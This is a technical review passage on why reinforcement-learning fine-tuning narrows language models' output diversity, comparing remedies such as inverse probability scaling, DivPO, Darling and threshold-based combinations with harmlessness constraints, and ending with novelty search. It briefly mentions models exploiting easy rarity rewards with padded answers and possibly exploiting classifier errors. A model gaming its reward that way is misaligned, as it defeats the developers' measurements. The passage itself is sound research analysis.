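The *advantage* of a response is its score minus the policy's current average score. If responses A and B have the same positive advantage but A is more common, training widens A's lead in probability, which makes A's next updates even larger.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse onto a few outcomes is inevitable, even when rewards are equal. Their equation doesn't support this when every outcome scores the same, because every advantage is then zero, and so is the growth rate, however unequal the probabilities are. Only sampling noise can then move the policy. That noise will cause drift in a method that reinforces each sampled response by its raw score, but not in GRPO.

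The feedback does operate when the good responses are tied but some responses are bad. Suppose a policy produces the river metaphor 60% of the time, the glacier metaphor 20% and something off-topic the other 20%. Good responses score 1 and off-topic ones 0, so the average is 0.8 and both metaphors have an advantage of 0.2. The river gains on the glacier at a rate of 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.08. By the time off-topic responses have fallen to 1%, the equation puts the river at about 90% and the glacier at about 9%. Removing the off-topic responses would have left them at 75% and 25%, so training has widened the river's lead even though both metaphors scored the same.

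A KL penalty should prevent this, because the best policy under the penalty keeps the original odds of 3 to 1. Sinha and colleagues think the penalty only resists collapse and needs careful tuning. However, *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) reports a simple simulation in which GRPO covered both equally rewarded regions with every positive penalty tested.

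Real training doesn't match this theory exactly. Some developers drop the penalty altogether, and others implement it in a way that changes its effect. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) show in *A Comedy of Estimators* that the version popularised by GRPO produces biased updates, so training doesn't optimise the stated objective. Dymetman (2026) notes in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that a model may be unable to represent the best policy exactly, and that the closest policies it can represent can be much less diverse.

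Dymetman gives an example with five possible outputs, three of them valid. Removing the invalid outputs and keeping the base model's relative odds would give the valid ones probabilities of 20%, 44% and 36%. One policy comes close to these shares but is invalid 7% of the time. Another is invalid only 2% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. As the penalty weight β shrinks, validity counts for more, and eventually the objective ranks the second policy higher. A developer who weakens the penalty to reduce errors may therefore also get a narrower model.

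Experiments confirm that correct solutions become less varied. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) built a set of problems that each have several correct solutions, with a program to identify which one a model found. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with three methods on five kinds of problem, and the variety among correct solutions fell in 14 of the 15 cases. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way. After training with a variant of GRPO, it did so for as few as 22. A much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered 128 graph-colouring problems eight times each and got every answer right, but gave only 1.16 different colourings per problem on average. Since these answers are all verifiably correct, quality can't explain why a model gives one so much more often than the others.

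Some methods favour common answers even more strongly. In the self-distillation that Nicolicioiu and colleagues studied, a copy of the model receives one of the model's own correct answers and then guides the model's training. The copy is more likely to receive a common answer, and it gives higher scores to text that resembles the answer it received. Even the policy that best meets the training objective can therefore widen the gap in probability between equally correct answers. Models trained this way found paths through graphs accurately but used few different routes, and they failed completely on a test that blocked some of the usual routes.

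### Dividing the reward by frequency

To stop the feedback, Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the share of the group that has the same outcome, which they call *inverse probability scaling*. Take the earlier example of seven river metaphors and one glacier, with every score equal to 1. The rivers make up 7/8 of the group, so each gets a reward of 8/7, or about 1.14, and the glacier gets 8. These rewards equal the inverse cluster size from the previous section multiplied by the size of the group. GRPO then makes the glacier more likely. The bonus shrinks as the glacier becomes more common, and training settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward.

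They tested this with a small model, Gemma-3 4B, on puzzles whose valid answers researchers can list in full. The table shows what share of those answers the trained models found.

| Task | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Working out which variables cause which | 16% | 44% |
| Reconstructing block structures from above | 32% | 90% |
| Finding logical formulas that fit the data | 10% | 61% |

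These are large gains, but the puzzles suit the method unusually well. Each answer scored either 1 or 0, so making probability proportional to reward gave every valid answer an equal share and the rest nothing. The method can work less well with graded scores. If one response scores 1 and 1,000 others score 0.01 each, the total is 11, so the good response gets only 1/11 of the probability, about 9%, and the other 91% goes to responses that score a hundredth as much. If all the responses started out equally likely, the standard objective with β at 0.1 would give the good response about 95%.

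The result also depends on where zero is on the scale. Adding one point to every score doesn't change the differences between them, so a Bradley–Terry reward model would predict the same preferences. But the good response would now score 2 against 1.01 for each of the others, and its share would fall from 9% to 0.2%. Preference scores have no natural zero and can be negative, so "proportional to reward" is hard to apply to them.

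Sinha and colleagues did use graded scores in a drug design test, where their method found more high-scoring molecules than the standard one. But a chemist who screens thousands of candidates can throw the poor ones away, while someone who asks a chatbot one question has to rely on the one answer it gives.

Training can also interrupt the feedback without rewarding rarity. d'Aliberti and colleagues store one example of each correct solution the model has found and train on all of them equally often, leaving the rewards unchanged. A solution the model found once gets as much of this training as one it found a hundred times. This improved both accuracy and variety across three small models. The method needs a program that can tell one solution from another, and no such program exists for metaphors.

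### Do raters prefer familiar text?

So far the scores themselves have been taken at face value. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that they also favour common responses, because people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. They call this *typicality bias* and model it as

score = true usefulness + w × ln(probability under the base model) + noise

where w measures how strongly raters favour typical text. To estimate w, they took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a public set of human ratings. The two responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same rating for correctness. The researchers then tested whether the more probable one got a higher rating for helpfulness. It tended to, with w at about 0.57 when Llama 3.1 405B supplied the probabilities and 0.65 when GLM 4.5 did.

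Putting the biased score into the formula for the best policy gives

policy probability ∝ (reference probability)^(1 + w/β) × e^(true usefulness/β)

When two responses are equally useful, training now raises the reference model's odds between them to a power greater than 1 instead of preserving them, so the more typical response becomes even more likely. With w at 0.57 and β at 0.1, the power would be 6.7, and odds of 3 to 1 would become about 1,600 to 1.

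That figure is probably far too high for most responses. Zhang, Yu and colleagues estimated w from the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For a response of 100 tokens, this means dividing w by 100, which lowers the power to about 1.06 and turns odds of 3 to 1 into only 3.2 to 1. With β at 0.01, the same response would have odds of 5.6 to 1. So typicality bias can matter a lot when answers are short or the penalty is weak, but the estimate doesn't show that it is the main cause of collapse in general.

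It is also unclear how much of w is bias. Equally correct responses can differ in clarity, organisation and completeness, and all of these may make a response both more helpful and more probable under a base model. A rater who prefers a plain explanation to an equally accurate but convoluted one isn't making a mistake. Isolating the bias would require pairs of responses that differ only in familiarity, which are hard to find.

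Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose a remedy that requires no training. The user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of one joke. In creative writing, this *Verbalized Sampling* produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of an ordinary request and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. The probabilities may not be what helps, though. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original Verbalized Sampling prompt with a plain request for all the answers to simple questions. Over the first 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possibilities with the plain request and 78% with Verbalized Sampling. For Llama 8B the figures were 92% and 89%. With either prompt, trained models can produce many responses that they rarely give when asked for only one, so some of the variety that training seems to destroy is still available.

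### Would a reward for rarity only restore the balance?

These findings support an argument for rewarding rarity even if rarity has no value. Being common in the reference model doesn't make a response better, yet standard training favors the more common of two equally rewarded responses and often makes common responses even more common. On this view, a rarity term only cancels an unearned advantage, and a developer who refuses to add one is favoring the common response.

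The argument rules out the objection that doing nothing is the neutral choice, but it doesn't establish what a correction should aim for. Suppose the reference model favours the river over the glacier by 3 to 1, 55% of raters prefer the river, and β is 0.1. Standard training would leave the glacier with about 4% of the probability. The table shows how many points a developer would have to add to the glacier's score to reach each of three targets.

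| Target | Glacier's share | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| The reference model's odds | 25% | 0.20 |
| The raters' preferences | 45% | 0.29 |
| Equal shares for acceptable responses | 50% | 0.31 |

The first target cancels the raters' slight preference for the river, which makes sense only if that preference is a bias. The second keeps the preference but discards the reference model's odds. The third discards both. None of them justifies making the glacier more common than the river.

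GX-Chen and colleagues choose equal shares. Their method picks the acceptable response that is most probable under the reference model as an anchor, and gives every response above a quality threshold the score

anchor's score + β × ln(anchor's reference probability / response's reference probability)

In the formula for the best policy, the added term exactly cancels the difference in reference probability. If the reference model's odds matched the 604 rivers and 22 glaciers that Schaeffer and colleagues counted, the glacier would need 3.3β extra points to become as likely as the river. When β is 0.1, that is 0.33 points, about the lead a response has when 58% of raters prefer it. In the researchers' experiments, this adjustment improved both quality and diversity. The drawback is that it removes all differences in quality above the threshold, so a brilliant metaphor ends up no more likely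 than one that barely passes.

The required bonus is small and easy to overshoot. In the example with 3 to 1 odds, a fixed bonus of 0.25 points would give the glacier 35% of the probability when β is 0.1 but 98% when β is 0.01, and the developer would then have replaced one repetitive metaphor with another. A bonus that shrinks as a response becomes more common, as in Soft Preference Learning or inverse probability scaling, avoids this.

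Some of the tilt toward common responses is useful. Part of it reflects real differences in quality, part averages out raters' mistakes, and staying close to the reference model gives some protection against responses that exploit a faulty reward model. Removing the whole tilt would remove these benefits too. The case for correcting it is strongest when a program has verified that the answers are equally correct, because the feedback that Sinha and colleagues describe can favour the common answer for reasons unrelated to merit. The case is weaker for open-ended writing, where nobody yet knows how much of the raters' preference for familiar text is a mistake.

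Most of the entropy that OLMo lost in Parikh's census disappeared during supervised fine-tuning, which also limits what a later correction can recover. Restoring the fine-tuned model's odds would bring back at most the 0.26 bits lost after that stage. Giving every acceptable answer an equal share would add much more variety, but it would make answers more varied than the base model's. That goes beyond correcting the effects of training, so a developer who wants that much variety has to argue that it is worth having.

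## Ways of combining rarity with helpfulness and harmlessness

A developer who wants more variety than the base model offers must decide how much helpfulness to give up for it, and whether to give up any harmlessness. The rule for combining the scores determines both, sometimes without anyone noticing. The table shows three invented, harmless responses to one prompt.

| Response | Quality | Rarity |
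|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.50 | 1.0 |

B looks like the sensible choice because it is almost as good as A and much less common. Whether a training method favours B depends on how the method combines the two columns.

### Several rewards and weighted sums

Reinforcement learning normally maximises a single reward, while *multi-objective reinforcement learning* keeps a separate reward for each goal. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues recommend it in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) for AI systems that must serve conflicting values or groups of people.

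A response with a quality of 0.80 and a rarity of 0.5 is worse than B on both scores, so someone who cares only about these two goals has no reason to pick it. The *Pareto front* is the set of options that no other option beats in this way. A, B and C are all on it, because switching between any two of them raises one score and lowers the other.

The usual way to choose among the responses is a weighted sum, quality + w × rarity. This makes rarity an independent reason to prefer a response, and w sets how much quality a point of rarity is worth. Equal weights (w = 1) are a substantive choice, though they may look neutral, because they treat a full point of rarity as worth a full point of quality. With equal weights, A scores 1.00, B 1.45 and C 1.50, so C wins despite its mediocre quality. A wins when w is below 0.1, B wins when it is between 0.1 and 0.875, and C wins when it is higher.

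Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scalar reward is not enough* that some options on the Pareto front can't win at any weight. Suppose a response D has a quality of 0.65 and a rarity of 0.8. It is rarer than B and has higher quality than C, but it beats B only if w is above 1 and beats C only if w is below 0.75. This matters less for a policy that answers many people, because alternating between B and C gives the same average rarity as D and a slightly higher average quality. But someone who asks once gets either B or C, not the average.

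Weights can also fail in practice. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) report that when one goal is much easier than another, a model often concentrates on the easy one whatever the weights. Rarity is an easy goal, as the padded answers described earlier show. Liu and colleagues recommend giving the easier reward only when the harder one reaches a threshold. In their mathematics experiments, which rewarded correctness and brevity, this improved results on the prioritised goal more than a larger weight did.

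They also found a problem in GRPO itself. The standard version subtracts the group's average from each response's total reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. Two responses with total rewards of 0 and 1 end up at −0.71 and +0.71, and so do two with rewards of 0 and 2. A response that is both good and rare (2) therefore gains no more over one that is neither (0) than a response that is only rare (1) would. Liu and colleagues avoid this by normalising each reward separately before adding them up.

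### Products and the arbitrary zero

Multiplying quality by rarity gives A 0.09, B 0.51 and C 0.50, so B wins narrowly. This multiplier is harsher than the one in the first section, which added at most 50% to a score, because even a perfect response scores zero if its rarity is zero.

B's victory depends on where the quality scale starts. If every quality score rises by 1, the products become 0.19, 1.11 and 1.50, and C wins, although the differences in quality are the same as before. The algebra shows why:

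(quality + c) × rarity = quality × rarity + c × rarity

Adding a constant c to the quality scores has the same effect as adding rarity as an independent reason with weight c. In this example, adding 0.03 is enough to make C win. Subtracting 1 makes all the quality scores negative, so rarity then lowers a response's combined score and A wins.

The next table shows which response wins under each rule when somebody changes the quality scale but leaves the rest of the rule alone.

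| Rule | Original scores | Add 1 | Subtract 1 | Multiply by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality + rarity | C | C | C | A |
| Quality × rarity | B | C | A | B |
| Rarest with quality of at least 0.8 | B | C | None | C |
| Rarest in the top quarter of the quality range | B | B | B | B |

Changing a scale's unit or zero point does not affect which responses are better or by what proportion of the range. But changing the unit can affect results based on sums, moving zero can affect results based on products, and either change can affect which responses pass a fixed threshold.

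Preference-trained reward models have this weakness because their scores have no natural zero. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) notes that the zero can differ between prompts. According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly if its job is to pick the best one. Correct ranking isn't enough when the score is multiplied by rarity, because the same formula could reward rarity heavily in poems and punish it in recipes, without anyone having chosen either.

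Wang and colleagues solve the problem by choosing a reference response for each prompt and replacing the raw score with

ln(probability that a judge prefers the response to the reference)

Adding a constant to all the scores has no effect, because it shifts the response and the reference equally. Adding the logarithms of the probabilities of beating the reference on several goals ranks responses the same way as multiplying those probabilities. Suppose one response beats the reference 90% of the time on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness, while another beats it 45% and 99% of the time. Adding raw Bradley–Terry scores ranks them equal, because the second response's high harmlessness score makes up for its low helpfulness score. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.81 and 0.45, so the balanced response ranks higher. If the two judgements are independent, the product is the probability that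 the response beats the reference on both goals.

A developer could multiply this probability by rarity, and the product would have a meaningful zero. The choice of reference would still affect the result, but people can inspect a reference response and argue about it. Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference for harmlessness. For helpfulness, they used a score that only about 15% of the earlier model's responses exceeded.

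A product needs no such repair when a program checks the answers, because a score of 0 then means that the answer is wrong.

### Constraints for harmlessness

Adding scores for rarity, helpfulness and harmlessness lets a sufficiently unusual response make up for being somewhat harmful. Multiplying them can do the same, since doubling the rarity score compensates for halving the harmlessness score. Few developers would accept either result, and the alternative is to require a minimum level of harmlessness, however rare or helpful the response is.

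In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) scored helpfulness and harmlessness separately. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Annotators marked a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked pairs of responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, so a detailed answer about becoming a serial killer could win on helpfulness and lose on harmlessness. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a *cost model* on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The labels set the cost model's zero point, so harmful responses score above zero and harmless ones below.

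Training then maximises average helpfulness while keeping average cost under a limit. In practice, it maximises

average reward − λ × average cost

and adjusts λ as it goes, raising it while the cost is over the limit and lowering it when the cost is under. Over three rounds of training on Alpaca-7B, a small open model, human evaluators found gains in both helpfulness and harmlessness. Dai and colleagues also report a better balance between the two than with a fixed weight. Rarity could enter this formula as part of the reward, and a larger bonus for it would then push λ up instead of loosening the limit.

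A limit on the average cost of responses can still allow some harmful ones. Dai and colleagues started from the requirement that every response be harmless, but limited the average cost instead because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee the stricter version. If 99 responses have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49 and the policy passes. A bonus for rarity could make this worse, since the policy can meet the limit with many bland responses and a few unusual, harmful ones.

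Later methods tighten the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee that the trained model meets the constraint, and adds a test that the model must pass with high confidence. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes RAD, another successor to Safe RLHF, which constrains the distribution of costs and not just their average. It would be simpler to check each response separately before counting rarity in its favor, but this would only be as reliable as the checker.

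### Lexicographic order

In a *lexicographic order*, goals are ranked, and a lower goal counts only between options that are equal on every higher one. A developer could put harmlessness first, helpfulness second and rarity third, so that rarity only breaks ties. No weighted sum can reproduce this order in general, because any positive weight on rarity lets a large enough gain in rarity outweigh a small enough loss of helpfulness or harmlessness.

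Under strict lexicographic order, A wins among the three responses because it has the highest quality, however small its lead. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) therefore includes a tolerance, τ. An option remains eligible if its score on the current goal is within τ of the best remaining option's score. If τ is 0.05, B ties with A on quality and wins on rarity. If τ is 0.4, all three tie on quality and C wins because it is the rarest.

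Skalse and colleagues guarantee that their basic algorithm finds the exact lexicographic optimum only if τ is smaller than the smallest gap between any two options. In the example, τ would have to be less than 0.05, and rarity would then have no effect on the choice. They acknowledge that this condition is strong and that developers usually can't know the smallest gap in advance. For larger tolerances, they prove that the loss on the top goal is at most τ / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor that the algorithm applies to later rewards. If the whole response counts as one action with no later rewards, γ is 0 and the loss is at most τ. If every token counts as an action and γ is 0.99, the limit is 100 times τ, because small losses at each token can add up.

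A tolerance has an advantage over a fixed threshold on hard prompts. If the best response reaches only 0.7, a threshold of 0.8 excludes every response, while a tolerance still keeps the best ones. Its drawback is that adding a response can change which one wins, even if the new response doesn't win. Suppose a response with a quality of 0.92 and a rarity of 0 is added to the example, with τ still at 0.05. The cut-off rises to 0.87, B drops out, and A wins instead of B.

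### Diverse Preference Optimization

Lanchantin and colleagues built a threshold into the choice of preference pairs. Their method, Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), has four steps for each prompt:

1. The model writes a pool of responses, and a reward model or a fixed rule scores them.
2. The responses closest to the top score form one set, and those closest to the bottom score form another. A setting called ρ determines how close they must be, as a percentage of the gap between the pool's highest and lowest scores.
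3. The rarest response in the top set becomes the chosen response, and the most common one in the bottom set becomes the rejected response.
4. DPO trains the model on this pair.

When ρ is 0%, the method pairs the best response with the worst, as ordinary DPO commonly does. When ρ is 50%, every response belongs to one of the two sets. In the example with A, B and C, a ρ of 25% puts the upper cut-off at 0.80 and the lower one at 0.60. B becomes the chosen response, and C becomes the rejected one despite its rarity because it is alone in the bottom set.

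Since ρ is a share of the range, the method doesn't depend on the reward model's zero or unit, but it does depend on the lowest-scoring response in the pool. One garbled response with a score of −1 would increase the width of the range from 0.4 to 1.9 and lower the upper cut-off to 0.425, so C would qualify and win.

The first experiment used the request for invented people mentioned earlier. A rule gave a record 1 point if it was valid and complete, and 0 otherwise, so all valid records tied and rarity served only to break ties. The researchers drew 10,000 records from each model and divided the number of different names, cities and occupations by the number of valid records. Both trained models in the table learned from fresh samples throughout training, and DivPO measured rarity by word frequency.

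| Model | Different values (average) | Valid records |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 24% | 46% |
| After DPO | 9% | 99.99% |
| After DivPO | 54% | 99.8% |

The 24% figure makes the untrained model look more varied than it is, because it produced fewer valid records and so had fewer chances to repeat itself. The comparison with DPO doesn't have this problem. A separate reward model scored the records about equally in all three cases, so the extra variety did not measurably reduce their quality.

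The next experiment had no exact ties. Models listed five words for a story with a given title, and a reward model scored the lists. With ρ at 30%, DivPO's lists were 74.6% more diverse than DPO's and scored 6.4% lower. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 16 lists from each model had the same average score. DPO's lists contained 31 different words and DivPO's contained 58. The word "witness" appeared in 11 of DPO's lists. Some of DivPO's new words, such as "fathomless" and "perspicacious", are simply obscure, which is predictable when rarity is measured by the probability of the wording.

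Lanchantin and colleagues then had the original Llama write one-paragraph stories from these word lists, 16 for each title.

| Source of the word lists | Different words in the stories | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | 766 | 0.1609 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, ρ = 1% | 709 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 737 | 0.1625 |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 814 | 0.1600 |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 921 | 0.1528 |

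When ρ is 1%, the results are almost identical to DPO's. Each further increase in ρ brings more variety and a lower score, so raising ρ has much the same effect as increasing the weight on rarity in a sum.

### Darling

The model writes eight responses to each prompt, and Darling, the method of Li and colleagues introduced earlier, multiplies each response's quality score by the share of the other seven that differ from it in meaning. If all eight mean the same thing, each gets a reward of zero, and the model learns nothing from them even if some are much better written than others.

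Darling's results for a small mathematics model are in the earlier section. With a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, Darling beat training on correctness alone by 1.9 percentage points for single answers and 10.2 points for pass@128. For everyday requests, Li and colleagues trained Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real conversations. GPT-4o judged how often the trained model's answers beat a baseline's, with an adjustment for length. NoveltyBench counted the distinct answers in each set of ten. The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter model, including versions with and without GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

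| Training reward | Win rate | Distinct answers in ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| Quality, with division | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| Quality, without division | 52.6% | 2.28 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 |
| Quality + difference in meaning | 53.2% | 5.23 |
| Quality × difference in meaning, with division | 51.6% | 3.35 |
| Quality × difference in meaning, without division (Darling) | 55.2% | 5.49 |

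Li and colleagues present Darling as improving quality and diversity together, and compare its win rate of 55.2% with 48.7% for rewarding quality alone. More than half of that gap comes from dropping the division, which also raises the win rate for quality alone to 52.6%. The fair comparison is with that figure, and Darling leads it by under three points. On a separate set of creative writing prompts, the lead shrinks to 0.7 points (68.8% against 68.1%), well within the margin of error.

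This explanation doesn't apply to the gain in variety, which is much larger. That gain may still be somewhat overstated, because Li and colleagues trained Darling's classifier on the same human labels used to train the classifier that counts distinct answers in NoveltyBench. A model that learned to exploit the first classifier's mistakes might also benefit from similar mistakes in the second.

Sums and products performed similarly. Li and colleagues standardized quality and difference, subtracting the mean of each and dividing by its standard deviation, before adding them. The product did better on the win rate and slightly better on distinct answers. The sum did slightly better on creative writing (69.2% against 68.8%) and hard prompts (32.7% against 31.1%). Quality alone did best on hard prompts, with 33.9%. The differences on creative writing and hard prompts are small enough to be noise.

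They prefer the product because it needs no weight and no matching of scales. This is convenient, but the reward model for everyday requests was a Bradley–Terry model, whose zero point is arbitrary. The position of that zero affects how much rarity counts in the product, so a developer who uses a product still gives rarity a weight, which the reward model's training happened to set. For the mathematics problems, which are scored 0 or 1, the product works as its designers intended.

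One printed example also shows how a quality score can miss what the user asked for. The prompt asked where to shop for a leather wallet and said that one suggestion without the reasoning was enough. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model answered "Amazon" all four times. After training with Darling, it named Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, but each time it explained its choice at some length.

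### Two other designs

In their method, Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO), Chen and colleagues, whose city recommendations appeared earlier, add the quality scores of a group of responses to α times the logarithm of the group's diversity, measured by the volume that the embeddings span. Each response gets credit for how much smaller the volume would be without it, so the diversity term rewards a response's contribution to the group rather than rarity as such. They varied the weight α on a set of instruction-following tasks.

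| Training | Quality of one response | Best of ten | Different four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality alone | 5.65 | 8.39 | 64% |
| α = 0.5 | 5.84 | 8.79 | 69% |
| α = 1.0 | 5.92 | 8.73 | 69% |
| α = 1.5 | 5.47 | 8.56 | 79% |
| α = 2.0 | 5.42 | 8.69 | 82% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't need careful tuning, which is true for someone who will look at ten responses, because every weight then beats quality alone. But weights of 1.5 and above make things worse for someone who reads only one.

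The *mode-conditioned training* in *Forty Shades of Blue* combines a threshold with a sum. During training, the model answers each prompt in six numbered roles ("You are role 1" and so on). Every response earns a reward for quality, and those that pass the quality check mentioned earlier also earn the distance reward. The bar for the check depends on five responses that the original model wrote to the same prompt:

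threshold = lowest score + α × (highest score − average score)

If the reward model's scores for a prompt all shift by the same amount, the threshold shifts with them, so it doesn't matter that the scores' zero point is arbitrary. But the formula starts from the lowest score among the five responses. If their scores run from 4 to 10 with an average of 7, and α is 0.5, the threshold is 5.5. A response could then score below the original model's average and still earn the bonus.

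For comparison, the researchers removed the check and used plain weighted sums. A weight of 1 on diversity increased variety only modestly. Weights of 10 and 100 increased it much more, but accuracy on general tests fell when the model answered in its roles. With the check, Qwen3-8B gave 40 different shades of blue in 100 answers, up from 18 before training. Its average score on seven general tests, taken without roles, rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. DivPO scored 66.2% on the same tests, and the better of two Darling versions scored 62.7%.

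When the model could reason before answering, the average distance between its NoveltyBench answers tripled, but their quality score dropped from 4.90 to 3.39. The check therefore doesn't always protect quality. Unlike the other methods, *Forty Shades of Blue* lets a developer leave out the roles when a user wants one good answer, so the model doesn't have to trade quality for variety in every conversation.

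### How wide may a tie be?

Every tie-breaker needs a margin within which two responses count as tied. With Bradley–Terry scores, a developer can convert that margin into the share of raters who prefer the higher-scoring response. A lead of 0.2 points means 55% prefer it, 0.4 points about 60%, and 0.85 points about 70%. A developer who accepts a margin of 0.85 is willing to give users a response that about 70% of raters would rank below the alternative.

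If two responses count as tied whenever the evidence doesn't show which is better, and rarity breaks ties, then how often rarity matters depends on how much evidence there is. With 25 judgements on a pair, a split of 17 to 8 or worse would occur about 11% of the time even if people liked both responses equally. Detecting a 55–45 preference reliably takes several hundred judgements. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of how developers build preference data, adds that human raters often agree too little on complex reasoning and coding tasks, and that a single AI judge's verdicts are unstable. Worse judges would produce more ties, so a developer could justify choosing more unusual responses simply by measuring quality badly.

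The proposal still has some merit when scores are noisy. Part of any lead is then luck, so choosing a response with a slightly lower score loses less quality on average than the gap suggests. But in a large pool, many responses can pass the threshold by mistake. Suppose the threshold is 8, a response should score 7, and the scoring errors have a standard deviation of 1. The response passes 16% of the time. In a pool of 100 such responses, the size DivPO drew for each story title, about 16 would pass by mistake, and the rule would then pick among them by rarity alone. Averaging several judges, which Song recommends as a way to reduce noise, helps more than moving the threshold. If four independent judges halve the standard deviation, only about 2% pass by mistake.

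Critics might say that thresholds only hide a trade-off, and the DivPO results support this. A threshold also implies extreme exchange rates between rarity and quality. With a threshold of 0.80, no amount of rarity can make up for a quality of 0.79, while between 0.80 and 1.00 the smallest gain in rarity outweighs any loss of quality. Hardly anyone values the two goals that way. Adding a reward for quality above the threshold, as mode-conditioned training does, gives a more reasonable exchange rate there, but it brings back a weight. Even a constraint implies an exchange rate. In Safe RLHF it is the final value of λ, which shows how much helpfulness was given up for the last bit of harmlessness.

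Still, unlike a sum or a product, a threshold prevents a response that falls below it from earning a bonus for rarity, however large the bonus, if the scores are right. A threshold therefore suits harmlessness, where a developer wants a firm limit, and helpfulness when the margin is narrow. A developer can also form preference pairs from responses of nearly equal quality, so that they differ mainly in rarity.

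A developer can test whether a margin is narrow enough. For each of 1,000 prompts, the developer asks one person which is better, the best-scoring response or the rarer one that the rule would replace it with. Together, the answers estimate the overall preference to within about three percentage points. If people choose the best-scoring response 50% of the time, the responses treated as ties are equally good on average. If they choose it 60% of the time, the rule is sacrificing quality for rarity and the margin should be narrower.

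## Novelty search and rewards for rare correct solutions

The clearest evidence that variety is worth having comes from search problems, where researchers can count how often a method finds a solution. This evidence starts with evolutionary algorithms, which are much older than language models. These algorithms keep a population of candidate solutions, score them, make slightly altered copies of the best ones, and repeat this for many generations. The score usually measures progress towards a goal.

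Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argue that such a score can lead a search into a dead end. They give the example of a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when people try to pull their fingers out. People escape by pushing their fingers further in, so a search that scores each move by how far the fingers have come out will never find the solution.

### How novelty search works

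*Novelty search* ignores progress and rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. It repeats four steps:

1. Describe each candidate's behaviour in numbers. For a robot in a maze, these can be the coordinates of the place where it stopped.
2. Find the k most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of past behaviours. The candidate's novelty score is its average distance from them.
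3. Add the candidate to the archive if its score is above a set minimum.
4. Make altered copies of the candidates with the highest scores.

Because of the archive, a candidate that repeats an old behaviour receives little reward. The program uses the goal only to decide when to stop, by checking whether any candidate has reached it.

Lehman and Stanley tested the method on simulated robots that had a fixed time to get through a maze. The algorithm evolved the small neural network that steered each robot. For comparison, they ran the same algorithm with a score for how close to the goal the robot stopped, measured in a straight line, and again with random scores. The table shows how many of 40 runs produced a robot that reached the goal.

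| Score | Easier maze | Harder maze |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 | 3 |
| Novelty | 40 | 39 |
| Random | 21 | 4 |

Even in the easier maze, novelty search was about three times as fast, needing 18,274 trials on average against 56,334 for the goal-based score.

The harder maze has dead ends close to the goal, and the correct route first leads away from the goal. A robot stuck in a dead end therefore scores better on closeness than one that has started along the correct route, so the algorithm keeps copying the stuck robot. Under novelty search, reaching a dead end stops earning a high score once a few robots have ended up there, so the search moves on.

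The straight-line score caused the failure here. A score that measured distance along the corridors would have guided the robots well, but nobody can write one without knowing the route. Novelty is therefore most useful when people can recognise a solution but not partial progress towards it.

Novelty search also needs a sensible description of behaviour and a limited space to explore. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, robots in opposite corners could count as identical, and novelty search solved the harder maze in just 11 of 40 runs. When they removed two outer walls, it succeeded in 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 of 100 for search using the goal-based score. Without those walls, robots could leave the maze and keep finding new places to stop without getting any better at solving it.

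### Adding a standard of quality

One remedy is to reward new behaviour only if it meets a minimum standard. *Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction* (2010) calls this minimal criteria novelty search and compares it to nature, where every successful organism must survive and reproduce but can do so in many ways. In two maze experiments, this method found solutions more consistently than plain novelty search or a goal-based score. But some early candidates must meet the standard, or the search has nothing to reward.

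*Quality-diversity* methods look for the best example of each kind of solution. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) introduced a popular one, MAP-Elites, which divides the possible behaviours into cells. *Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (2017) describes the procedure. MAP-Elites picks a stored solution at random, alters it, and works out which cell the new version belongs in and how well it performs. It keeps the new version if that cell is empty or holds a worse one. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) point out in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* that this simple procedure needs a great many trials.

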